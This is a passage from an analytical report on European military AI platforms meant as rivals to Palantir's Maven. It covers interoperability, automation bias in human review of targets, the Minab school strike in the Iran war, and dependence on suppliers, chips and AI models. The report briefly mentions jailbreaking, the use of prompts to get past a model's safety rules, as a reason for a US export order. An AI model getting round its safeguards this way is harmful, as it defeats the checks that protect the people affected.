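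Security clearance could delay a European product more than any missing feature. David's team got Maven accredited for NATO's secure network in under six months, which he called a record. A new system assembled from several companies' products could easily take longer. Clearance also restricts the choice of AI, because few language models are available on classified networks. Europe is fairly well placed here, because NATO's Maven already runs a model from the French company Mistral, presumably on the classified network.

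Arcadia has the best design on paper for handling lost connections. Some European software already handles the simpler part of the problem. Airbus' *Turning Data into Decisions, Faster* describes the company's Fortion Tactical C2 as working on laptops and mobile devices, with or without a connection, and using little bandwidth. That may be enough for a patrol leader who needs a map, but a corps headquarters also needs the AI analysis to continue on local machines. No supplier appears to have published a test in which engineers cut the link and measured what still worked.

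The demand for speed conflicts with the other requirements. A ministry can get a prototype sooner by postponing security clearance or testing only where the network is good, but then the delivery date is a poor guide to when a brigade could use the software in war. France's "operational version" and Germany's prototype are both due by mid-2027, but they may differ in how close they are to wartime use.

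The public list of requirements does not include accuracy. No buyer appears to have named a maximum error rate, which is odd for software whose main job is to report what is on the battlefield and where.

### The case that nothing yet matches Maven

In May 2026 Admiral Vandier said that Maven had no real competitor. His opinion is more credible because he is French and has no obvious reason to understate the merits of a French product. But he spoke before the French took Arcadia to Poland in June, and about six months before Helsing launched Clarity.

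General Alexus Grynkewich, the American air force officer who is NATO's top commander, has praised Maven's ability to connect data. He has "yet to find anything" that can pull together such diverse data and let NATO make sense of it "as flexibly", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This ability is probably the hardest part for a rival to copy, since each old database needs its own connection.

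Grynkewich may know Maven well but know little about its rivals, since NATO bought it without a competition. He also commands American forces in Europe. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that American commands around the world already used Maven heavily to share and analyse planning data. Having the same software at both of his headquarters helps him a great deal, but it matters much less to a German brigade commander.

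Still, none of the European officials quoted on the subject claims to have an equal to Maven today. General Desmeulles promised a system that "will essentially be the equivalent of Maven" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven*). In the Defense News report that UNDEF republished, Colonel Frédéric Vola, a planner on the French army staff, said the British had a well-established concept for their own system but not yet "all the technological building blocks". Both sides agree that Maven is ahead but disagree about how much of its lead a European army needs.

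### What 80 per cent could mean

In November, Reuters reported a German estimate that the shortlisted products should achieve about 80 per cent of what is needed within a year. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, who could work for the ministry, the Bundeswehr or even a bidder, so it is a useful sign of the mood in Berlin but a poor basis for planning.

The phrase "what is needed" suggests that the person was measuring the products against German needs, not against everything Maven can do. A product with half of Maven's functions could still cover 80 per cent of the German list if the Bundeswehr had left out the jobs that SitaWare already does.

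Nobody has explained what the person counted. One possibility is functions. Palantir's own documentation, as CSIS summarises it, lists six baseline capabilities for Maven:

- managing the battlefield picture
- managing targets
- AI-supported planning and execution
- detecting objects in images
- help with releasing intelligence to partners
- generative AI

If all six counted equally, 80 per cent would be nearly five of them, and the effect would depend heavily on which one was missing. Without generative AI, officers would have to read and summarise more documents themselves. Without image detection, they would again have more video to watch than they have time for. A German brigade in Lithuania might badly miss the tool for releasing intelligence, because it would have to pass information to allies within minutes.

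The person may instead have meant 80 per cent of the databases that the Bundeswehr wants to connect. The remaining fifth would probably be the oldest and hardest to connect. If those included records of ammunition stocks, the software could show commanders where the enemy was but not whether their own units had enough shells to attack.

A replacement would have to meet some requirements in full. For example, a platform that meets only four-fifths of the security rules cannot go on a classified network. The most damaging gaps would probably be in exchanging data with allies and working offline, since German units would need both from the first day of a war, whereas they could manage for some time without AI summaries.

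The estimate of "within a year" is also unclear. A year counted from November 2026 would end between Vice Admiral Daum's target dates for a prototype and for full use, which The Straits Times reported. The estimate therefore fits his timetable if it describes a limited version in a few headquarters. If the year starts when Germany signs a contract, the date is later. The last fifth could also take longer than the rest, as with the French Artemis project, which still could not designate targets after nine years.

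### Shared formats and shared meanings

France and Germany cannot by themselves meet the requirement to exchange data with allies, because it also depends on what the allies use. NATO addresses this with common standards, which include the Federated Mission Networking (FMN) framework and standards for particular tasks, such as the two on security labels that NATO's version of Maven follows. Palantir calls those two "key building blocks" of FMN.

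A security label lets a German system determine whether it may show a French report to a Dutch officer. A data format lets it identify the position, time and type of object in the report. With both in place, the report appears as a symbol on the German map, but the two armies can still misunderstand each other.

Suppose a French unit drives over a bridge in armoured vehicles of about 25 tonnes and reports that it is "usable". A German battalion with Leopard 2 tanks, which weigh more than 60 tonnes, receives the report intact and plans its route across the bridge. The format worked, but "usable" meant different things to the two armies. NATO dealt with this particular problem long ago by giving bridges and vehicles load-class numbers that drivers can compare. Officers and engineers had to agree on those classes, and software could not have done it for them.

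AI adds categories for which such agreement is harder. A French and a German image model might both label an object "tank, 80 per cent". If the French developers tuned their model on summer images and the Germans on winter ones, that 80 per cent could be much more reliable from one model than from the other. A shared format can include the number, but the receiving headquarters also needs to know how far to trust it.

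Reports can also return to the system that sent them. Suppose a French drone detects a radar, and Arcadia sends the sighting to NATO's Maven. Maven passes it to the German platform, which later shares its own picture with the French. If the record lost its origin along the way, Arcadia could show a French sighting with an apparent German confirmation, although only one drone detected the radar. Systems can prevent this by keeping a permanent identifier and the original source with every record. Every system has to do so, because if one drops the identifier, the others can no longer use it to recognise the duplicate.

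Common standards also save work. Four separate systems, say Maven, Arcadia, a German platform and a British one, need six connections if engineers link each pair directly. If all 32 NATO members had their own system, they would need 496. With a common standard, each country has to connect its system only once. But information that has no field in the standard may be lost or end up as free text, which software handles less reliably.

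### If NATO and Poland run Maven and France and Germany do not

NATO countries "are free to choose what systems they use", a spokesman for the alliance's military headquarters told Defense News. Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a German officer in charge of military mobility at NATO, said in a newspaper interview that member states may pick other software but must make sure it connects to NATO's programs, according to Particle.news' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir's Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*.

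Under this rule, much of the work falls on the countries that leave Maven. French and German engineers would have to build the link and recheck it whenever Palantir or NATO changed something. They would also need cooperation from Palantir, which says it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia, or any other national system". Palantir has good reason to welcome such links, because they keep Maven at the centre of the alliance.

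Buying from the same company would make the problem easier for Poland but would not remove it. NATO's Maven already differs from the American one, and the Polish version, Saturn, will presumably have its own databases too, with Polish names for Polish units. Polish engineers should at least find the same kind of data model in both of the systems they are connecting.

In a war, a Polish division running Saturn might fight beside a German one running a German platform, both under a NATO headquarters that uses Maven. The divisions should be able to share the positions of their own units fairly easily, because these are simple records that NATO has long needed to exchange. Drone footage, the reasons behind an assessment, and unfinished plans are harder to share. The German staff might see a symbol for an enemy battalion but be unable to open the evidence for it, while the Polish staff could.

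The German staff would also lack the applications that NATO personnel are building inside Maven. David told the June conference that NATO would have "hundreds of builders" by the end of 2026. If allied staffs come to depend on one of those applications, for instance to book rail transport, German officers will need either access to Maven or the same function in their own system.

An alliance can still work with a mix of systems. NATO's members have always brought different command systems to operations, and liaison officers with telephones have covered the gaps. But this is slower, takes more staff, and makes it more likely that two headquarters will act on different pictures of the situation. Justel says several NATO countries have raised questions about interoperability with Maven, so choosing Palantir has not resolved the issue either.

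The German government seems to accept that its system must work with the French one. An internal note that Politico saw and TNW quoted says that Germany will have to share information with Arcadia, but that engagement with it "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform. In practice, Germany will have to agree on some definitions with the French before its own data model becomes expensive to change.

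### A common standard, but for aircraft

France and Germany have already promised a common data standard, though only for aircraft. After scrapping their joint fighter, they pledged to keep working on its "combat cloud", the data links between warplanes and the related software. Reuters' *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air defence data project to be outlined* (2026) reported in June that Merz had asked the defence ministers to work out the details by July.

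The Franco-German Defence and Security Council wants the "European collaborative combat standard" in its July conclusions to make "all European air systems" interoperable, including fighters and the drones that fly with them. Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) describes it as a European standard for the combat cloud. Each country could keep its own aircraft, and a German fighter could send its radar data to a French drone without both countries buying from one manufacturer. The conclusions call for an open, modular architecture with shared interfaces, but they set no date and name no existing standard as a starting point.

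A similar approach would suit headquarters software. The two governments could agree on how Arcadia and the German platform describe a unit, a place and a time, and let each army choose its own products. This would probably be easier than building one system together, because no company would have to give up its share of the work. It would also address much of Germany's objection to French suppliers.

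The conclusions do not extend the standard that far. They cover aircraft, networked armoured vehicles and the digital backbone in separate items, and do not require the three to fit together. A ground commander needs to know what the aircraft overhead have seen. If the air standard and the headquarters software use different definitions, engineers will have to translate between them within each country as well as between countries.

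### Many suppliers, each with a part of the system

Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary, thinks the main obstacle is that European knowledge is fragmented. The companies' specialities support his view: Systematic makes command software, ChapsVision searches databases, Safran.AI recognises objects in images, Mistral supplies language models and Helsing looks for targets. The field is still growing. Valarian and Arrakis, two British start-ups co-founded by former Palantir employees, raised money in July to challenge the company, according to The Star. European companies already sell products for most of the functions a headquarters needs, but none has shown that it can make all the parts work together for a large headquarters.

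Fragmentation need not prevent Europe from building a replacement. Maven also began with many suppliers, but they had one main customer, the Pentagon, and Palantir eventually put the parts together. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in its 2027 budget alone. European suppliers face several smaller customers, and the Dutch, the Germans and the French are each choosing their own combination of products.

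Ifri's *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech*, a February 2026 memo from the French think tank, says that start-ups and established arms companies have not settled how to work together, and calls for explicit rules to govern their cooperation. In one attempt at such cooperation, Airbus has partnered with Comand AI and plans to build the start-up's planning software, Prevail, into its own range. An army could then buy a young company's AI with a large company's support.

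Someone still has to be responsible for the whole system. If a large arms company does the integration, it may favour its own products, giving one manufacturer the kind of control that Justel wants to end. If the ministry does it, it has to compete with companies for software engineers. Integration by the ministry fits Justel's hopes for an open system and Daum's reluctance to let industry staff into the national database, but judging by Artemis, it is difficult in practice.

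Money could also bring the suppliers together. An analyst quoted by The Star in July argued that guaranteed demand under a "Buy European" framework might be the EU's most powerful tool for software independence. But according to TNW, the EU's rules on European content cover hardware in detail and barely mention software. Even with better rules, several governments would have to buy the same product at about the same time, and Poland has just committed to Maven until late 2031.

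## Human review of targets and the risk of error

Buyers have said little publicly about how often the software may be wrong. When critics raise the subject, suppliers usually answer that a person checks every target before anyone attacks it. The protection this gives depends on what that person can see and how long they have to look.

### How one record can look like several

Suppose a ten-year-old entry in an intelligence database lists a building as a barracks. Software copies the entry to the battlefield map. A planning tool then adds the building from the map to a list, and a language model summarises the list for the morning briefing. An officer who doubts the briefing can check it against the list, the map and the database, but all three will agree with it because the information comes from the same old entry.

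Agreement between sources is useful only if the sources could have disagreed. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about the same building about one time in a hundred, but if the second source copied the first, the risk is still one in ten, however often the claim appears.

Partial copying is harder to notice. An analyst who knows that the database lists a building as a barracks may well see a barracks in a new satellite image. When the analyst confirms the entry, it gets a new date, and the old mistake looks like a recent finding. Paper files had this problem too. Software spreads the mistake faster, but it can also record the origin of every entry, which would let a careful reviewer discover the copying.

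### Automation bias

People tend to accept what an automated aid proposes, even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

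A reviewer at a headquarters might overlook a school because the software did not flag it, or approve a wrong label even though a photograph clearly shows the error.

Training seems to help, though a small amount may not. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result only suggests how officers under pressure might behave.

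Better software can make reviewers less careful. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 report cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Anyone using a system that is wrong this often soon learns to check it. Current models are probably much better. But a system that is right 99 times out of 100 would still make ten errors in 1,000 proposals a day, and a reviewer can go a long time without finding one and may stop looking properly.

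### Maven in the war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the main public case of target review at this speed. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

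A second figure, 5,000 targets in 96 hours, needs more caution. Jessica Dorsey, the Dutch university lecturer who gave it, said this left an average of 70 seconds to verify each target, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. But a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the American total at 5,500 targets by the twelfth day. If both figures covered American strikes alone, the United States would have hit only 500 targets in the eight days after those 96 hours. Dorsey's number may include Israeli strikes.

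The 70 seconds is 96 hours divided by 5,000, not a measure of how long anyone looked at a target. Many people review targets at the same time, and planners had picked many of these targets long before the war. Some targets may have had hours of attention and others almost none.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, nevertheless told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, similarly warned the BBC in a report that MyJoyOnline republished. Neither gave measured review times, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

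Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that Maven is a "support tool" and that faster decisions result from greater efficiency. This is a reasonable defence if staff use the time they save to check targets. They can also use it to find more targets, and Feldstein thinks armed forces mainly use the systems for this. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000.

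### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead in all, and other estimates are higher. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American intelligence still listed the building as part of the base.

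O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Most of what is public therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists. They blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but some of these explanations are much better supported than others.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described the press reports in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to those reports, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reportedly reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

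The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. At least two intelligence databases have never had a connection to it. The Pentagon thus had advanced software for combining data, but the data planners used did not include the one remark that mattered.

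There is less evidence about ignored warnings, but it is specific. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that important databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, for "expediency" according to two sources. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The entry had been wrong for years and someone could have checked it during those weeks, so seventy seconds per target, even if the figure were right, would not explain this failure.

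AI's role is the least clear part of the strike. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven reportedly adopted the false military label and nobody verified it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts instead. They say the compound was probably on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

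Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. This may well be true in a narrow sense, because a program can work as intended and still display a false record. It would be more useful to know whether Maven showed commanders the age of the entry and whether anyone had tried to connect the tool that held the analyst's note, but neither is public. On the available evidence, Minab is a much better example of bad data passing through several reviews than of people trusting AI too much.

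In September a fact-finding mission commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

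The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. An armed force can't hand this duty to a supplier, so a European army would have it whether its software came from Palantir or Helsing.

### What suppliers and governments promise

Helsing has published stricter rules for its Clarity software than Palantir's public statements describe for Maven. Stanciuc reports that Clarity can nominate a target only after independent sources match, the software's confidence is high, and an operator confirms the finding. The operator reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises every transfer to a weapon. Clarity records each decision with the name of the person who made it. It also links its assessments to the underlying evidence, according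 to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026).

The rule about independent sources would be valuable if it worked, because it addresses the copying problem. Helsing has not publicly explained how the software decides whether two sources are independent. Images from two satellite companies are separate sources in one sense, but an AI model that labelled both could make the same mistake twice. At Minab, a drone image and a database entry might both have seemed to indicate a military building if an analyst had used the entry to interpret the image.

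A high confidence score is also useful only if it is accurate. Livingstone cites a US Air Force test from 2021 in which a targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. That program is old, and newer ones may produce much more accurate scores. A buyer can check by comparing a program's scores with its results on the buyer's own images, including images taken in bad weather.

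Recording who approved each target should encourage reviewers to take care, but it doesn't show whether they opened the evidence or approved the target after two seconds at the end of a long shift.

These are all Helsing's own descriptions of its designs, and there is no published evidence of how the designs perform. It isn't known whether the German army's November trial in Lithuania tested these rules.

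Palantir promises less. Mosley told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision", but said that the armed forces decide who may make which decisions. Mosley's description would cover both a team that studies a building for three days and a pilot who has a few seconds. In an example a Palantir representative gave Janes, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

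Public government policies are similarly broad. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to clear human responsibility, AI whose workings people can understand and trace, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries proposed banning lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They also proposed rules to keep other weapons with autonomous functions under appropriate human control.

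The Franco-German proposal concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Software that recommends targets to an officer falls outside the proposed ban, even if the officer approves every recommendation. NATO's principles cover such software but set no minimum time for review and do not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors. General Justel has said that French commanders make the decisions when they use the army's language model, which is a statement of intent. Neither France nor Germany appears to have published detailed rules for reviewing targets in Arcadia or the German platform. No published test measures how well NATO's reviewers catch Maven's mistakes.

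American policy requires commanders to decide whether to strike and to distinguish military from civilian objects. But a separate review of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate is optional, The Decoder reports, and it is unclear whether one took place for Minab.

### What reviewers would need from a European system

A reviewer needs to know how old the evidence is, and a single date on each record isn't enough. Several people had reviewed the Minab site after 2019, so a "last reviewed" date could have looked reassuring even though the imagery behind the target was seven years old. A European system should show the date of the newest evidence separately from the date of the last edit. Judging by the American databases, a warning alone also achieves little if a commander can dismiss it. An army could require anyone who overrides a warning to give a reason and get a second person's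 approval.

Disagreement should also remain visible after the software has merged the reports. A common operational picture normally shows one symbol with one label, which is convenient but causes problems when someone doubts the label. The 2019 remark would have been most useful beside the target entry, where every later reviewer would have had to address it. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. French and German officials could answer the same questions before they choose a data model, so that the software includes a place to record doubts.

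Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". To make that check possible, the log has to preserve what the reviewer saw at the time, since the database may have changed before investigators open it. The right people also need access to the log. CNN's sources said that US Central Command had restricted what investigators learned about Minab to a handful of officers, although commanders still planning strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

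Time to review is the hardest of these to build into software, because commanders will be under pressure to use any time they save for something else. Exercise organisers could at least measure how much time reviewers need by putting a known number of false records into the system, counting how many the reviewers catch, and repeating the test at a faster pace. The results would show roughly how many targets a given staff can review before its checks become a formality. Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them", but France and Germany could ask for such a test in their contracts.

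## Who controls the data, the software and the suppliers

An army can ask for a place to record doubts, or for a test with false records, but it needs some control over the software to be sure of getting them. A headquarters depends on its supplier in at least six ways, though European politicians usually discuss control as a single question of sovereignty. A government can deal with some of these dependencies cheaply, but others are beyond any European country for now.

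| Layer | What a supplier or its government could do | What local hosting or a contract can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copy it, or hand it over under a legal order | Local hosting without remote access prevents most of this |
| Servers | Switch off a service that runs on the supplier's machines | The army's own servers keep running |
| Source code | Refuse to show it or change it | Only a contract that hands over the code helps |
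| Updates and support staff | Stop or delay them | A contract can promise them, but a government order can override it |
| AI models | Block access or withhold newer versions | A model stored locally keeps working but becomes outdated |
| Chips | Refuse to sell new ones | Chips already delivered keep working, and spares buy time |

### Data, servers and American law

European worries about American access to data focus on the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018. ai-monitor's *#weristhierderdumme #palantir* (2026), a blog post highly critical of Palantir, points out that the act can require American providers to hand over data even when the servers are in Europe. It concludes that anyone who handles critical data through an American provider loses real control of it.

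The US CLOUD Act covers only data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", and US authorities need a warrant or another legal order to get it. They could use the act to obtain a database that Palantir hosted in its own cloud in Frankfurt. If the Bundeswehr kept the same database on its own servers and Palantir had no access to it, the company would have nothing to hand over.

The location of the server therefore matters less than who can log in to it. A supplier may also see data when its engineer connects remotely to fix a fault, or through the error reports that software sends to its maker, which can contain scraps of data. Vice Admiral Daum's refusal to let industry staff into the national database rules out the engineer's access, but the Bundeswehr would have to stop the error reports separately.

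The CLOUD Act is probably not the main risk for NATO members, because it is mostly a tool for criminal investigations and European allies already share a good deal of battlefield data with American commanders. But a government may want to keep some things from its allies, such as its assessment of one of them, and it can do so only if it decides who gets access.

Keeping a copy of Maven on local servers also protects an army against losing the software altogether, but an army can't keep a copy of a satellite network. In November, Ukraine reported further significant disruptions to its access to the satellite services of Elon Musk's SpaceX along the entire front line, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters gave no cause, so the disruptions are not evidence that anyone cut Ukraine off deliberately. A technical fault and a political decision would have had the same immediate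 effect on a unit at the front, and Ukrainian engineers could not have repaired either. Arcadia's field servers would also need some kind of link to exchange data, and choosing a French software supplier would not put that link under French control.

### Source code, updates and support staff

In *Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026), a video report by the German broadcaster DW, the cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker argues that Palantir's "black box" design has intensified German scrutiny of the company. A customer who cannot read the source code can still test the software by feeding it records with known answers. But testing will not show why the software merged two reports, and the customer cannot correct the fault without the supplier.

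Local hosting does nothing about this, because a supplier can install a program on a customer's server without revealing how it works. A contract can require the supplier to deliver the code, as Helsing did with its software for combat aircraft. It can also require the supplier to deposit a copy with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Neither arrangement helps much if the army lacks engineers who can understand and maintain a very large program.

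Palantir says it cannot lock customers out of copies they run themselves. If that is true, a sudden switch-off is unlikely, and the greater danger is that a copy would gradually become less usable without updates. Officers could still open the map on the day updates stopped. Some months later, though, an ally might change the format of its messages, and its reports would no longer arrive. If someone discovered a security flaw that nobody could fix, the security authorities might take the software off the classified network.

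Washington could forbid software updates. Nothing public suggests that it has considered this for Maven, and a ban would hurt an alliance whose top commander is an American general. Delays for ordinary commercial reasons are more likely. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, as American demand surged, Karp said Palantir "really doesn’t have the bandwidth to do anything that’s difficult outside of America". The company did take on Poland's contract later that year, but a European ministry with a difficult request may still have to wait while Palantir serves the Pentagon first.

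Leaving Palantir also takes a long time. Ynet's *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* reports that French officials had long described the domestic intelligence service's use of Palantir as a temporary solution. By the time the current contract runs out, the service will have used Palantir for about 13 years, even though France cares more than most countries about having its own technology.

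### AI models and the American order of June 2026

In the clearest recent case of a government withholding technology from its allies, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the American company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend exports of its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get hold of the models, and that people would use them for cyberattacks.

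Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's foreign staff. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. DW reported that Washington's concern was jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic said the problems were minor and that rival models had them too.

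The cut-off lasted only days, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *European Anxiety Over Tech Sovereignty*. But American policy stayed hard to predict. OpenAI had to release its GPT 5.6 model in stages that month because of government concerns, and at the start of July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes Washington as swinging between export controls and wider access for allies.

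The effect of such an order on a headquarters depends on where the model runs. Staff can lose access overnight to a model they reach over the internet. NATO's version of Maven uses models from Mistral, which the American order did not affect, and from Meta. Many of Meta's models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Washington could stop Meta from releasing the next one, but it can't delete the copies that armies already have.

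Karp has also argued for this approach. *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path* reports that he told Fox Business open-weight models suit Palantir's customers best and sometimes outperform the most advanced closed ones. He has urged the Trump administration not to ban them. Palantir benefits from this advice, because a customer who can easily swap models depends less on the model's maker but still depends on the platform. The advice is also sensible for Europe. An army can keep using a local model after a cut-off, although at the present pace it will fall behind within a year or two if it never receives a newer one.

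The June order concerned general-purpose models, not military software, and some European politicians have overstated what it shows about Palantir. But it did change the argument in Europe, because until then critics had only imagined an American cut-off. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the order undermined the administration's own efforts to export American AI, and that Washington needs a more coherent and transparent policy to build trust.

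### American chips in a French supercomputer

France has pushed hardest for independence, but its most important military AI computer uses American hardware. The armed forces have operated the supercomputer, called ASGARD, since September 2025. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes it as Europe's most powerful supercomputer dedicated to defence AI. Hewlett-Packard designed it, and it uses Nvidia chips. The French telecoms company Orange manages its software layer, and France fully controls its operation.

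Washington could not easily access or stop such a machine, but it could block the sale of replacement and next-generation chips. The ministry acknowledges this dependence and responds by applying strict data-security standards to foreign companies now and helping to build a European hardware industry in the long run. A contract offers little protection against an export ban, though a stock of spare parts would keep the computer running for some years.

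Whether Arcadia uses ASGARD is not public. Arcadia's own field servers presumably also contain American or Asian chips, since Europe makes few that can run large AI models. The German platform will have the same problem, as Maven does, so chips are a poor reason to prefer one of the three systems over another.

RSIS concludes that France can achieve operational autonomy for its armed forces but is unlikely to become technologically independent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every layer of AI and should not try to cut themselves off. The ministry's own AI platform, GenIAI, shows that operational autonomy is feasible. More than 100,000 people use it for translation, summaries and administrative work on the ministry's secure network. It relies on American chips, but it can run without a connection to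 any foreign company.

### Palantir's reply

Palantir's best argument about sovereignty comes from Ukraine. Karp told *Bild* that when Ukrainians conduct air defence or targeting, "almost all the code is written by them and controlled by them", according to Harici's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp criticizes Germany over reluctance to award military contracts*. He said Palantir has no access: "I cannot stop them from doing it." He therefore sees no sovereignty issue.

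If the description is accurate, it resolves the concern about data and much of the concern about a sudden switch-off, but it doesn't cover the underlying layers of software. Karp also called Palantir's products "an operating system for war", and people who write programs for an operating system still depend on the company that maintains it. The Ukrainians may control all the code in their targeting applications but be unable to repair the platform those applications run on. They also have many software engineers with combat experience. An army that has to hire contractors to write its applications would have less control than Ukraine, even with the same contract.

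In the same interview, Karp also argued that the people distributing European money had no idea how to spend it, and that the result would be entrenched interests producing "inadequate and dysfunctional technologies" that governments would struggle to get rid of. The argument is self-serving, but it has some merit. The French kept paying for Artemis for years partly because military intelligence saw no credible alternative. However, governments can also struggle to replace a good product, as Palantir's long stay at the French intelligence service shows.

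His tone has since become harsher. In Warsaw on 27 November, the day Poland signed its contract, Karp called European innovation officials "half-idiots or cowards", *Demi idiots* reports (Belfiore, 2026). Märkische Oderzeitung's *Palantir-Chef* carried much the same remark in its headline. Citing the German technology site Golem, ai-monitor reported that Karp also called the state of German technology an unqualified disaster and the decision to do without Palantir negligent. The insults add nothing to his case, and they would make it harder for a German minister to defend buying Maven in parliament.

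Palantir has supporters in European politics. The presidents of Lithuania and Poland met Karp at the UN General Assembly in September. The same week, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, a Lithuanian, called Palantir "a great company", Euronews (2026) reported. Countries near Russia may reasonably worry more about lacking working software in the next few years than about depending on an American supplier.

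### Control of data as the nearer aim

Admiral Vandier's more modest short-term aim for Europe covers data control, intellectual property and decisions about sharing information, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. He attributes the wider dependence to decades of underinvestment in cloud computing and semiconductors. He also says companies offering alternatives must prove they can deliver working systems quickly.

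Vandier's aim is attractive because a government can pursue it with the software it already has. To do so, the government needs its own servers, a rule about who may log in, security labels on its records and a contract that lets it take its data away. Poland could insist on all four for Saturn.

Intellectual property is the harder part. NATO staff have built more than 50 applications inside Maven. Even if NATO owned them all, they would probably need substantial rewriting to run on another company's platform. The links between objects in the ontology may not transfer easily either. A customer can export lists of aircraft and airfields as plain tables, but someone then has to rebuild the connections and the rules for changing them. A buyer who wants to be able to switch suppliers should ask for a trial export before signing to check what transfers.

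An army that controls its data is still exposed if updates stop, and that control does not help anyone inspect the software. Vandier presents control of data as a first step. The risk is that a government takes this step, announces that it has achieved sovereignty and loses interest in the remaining steps.

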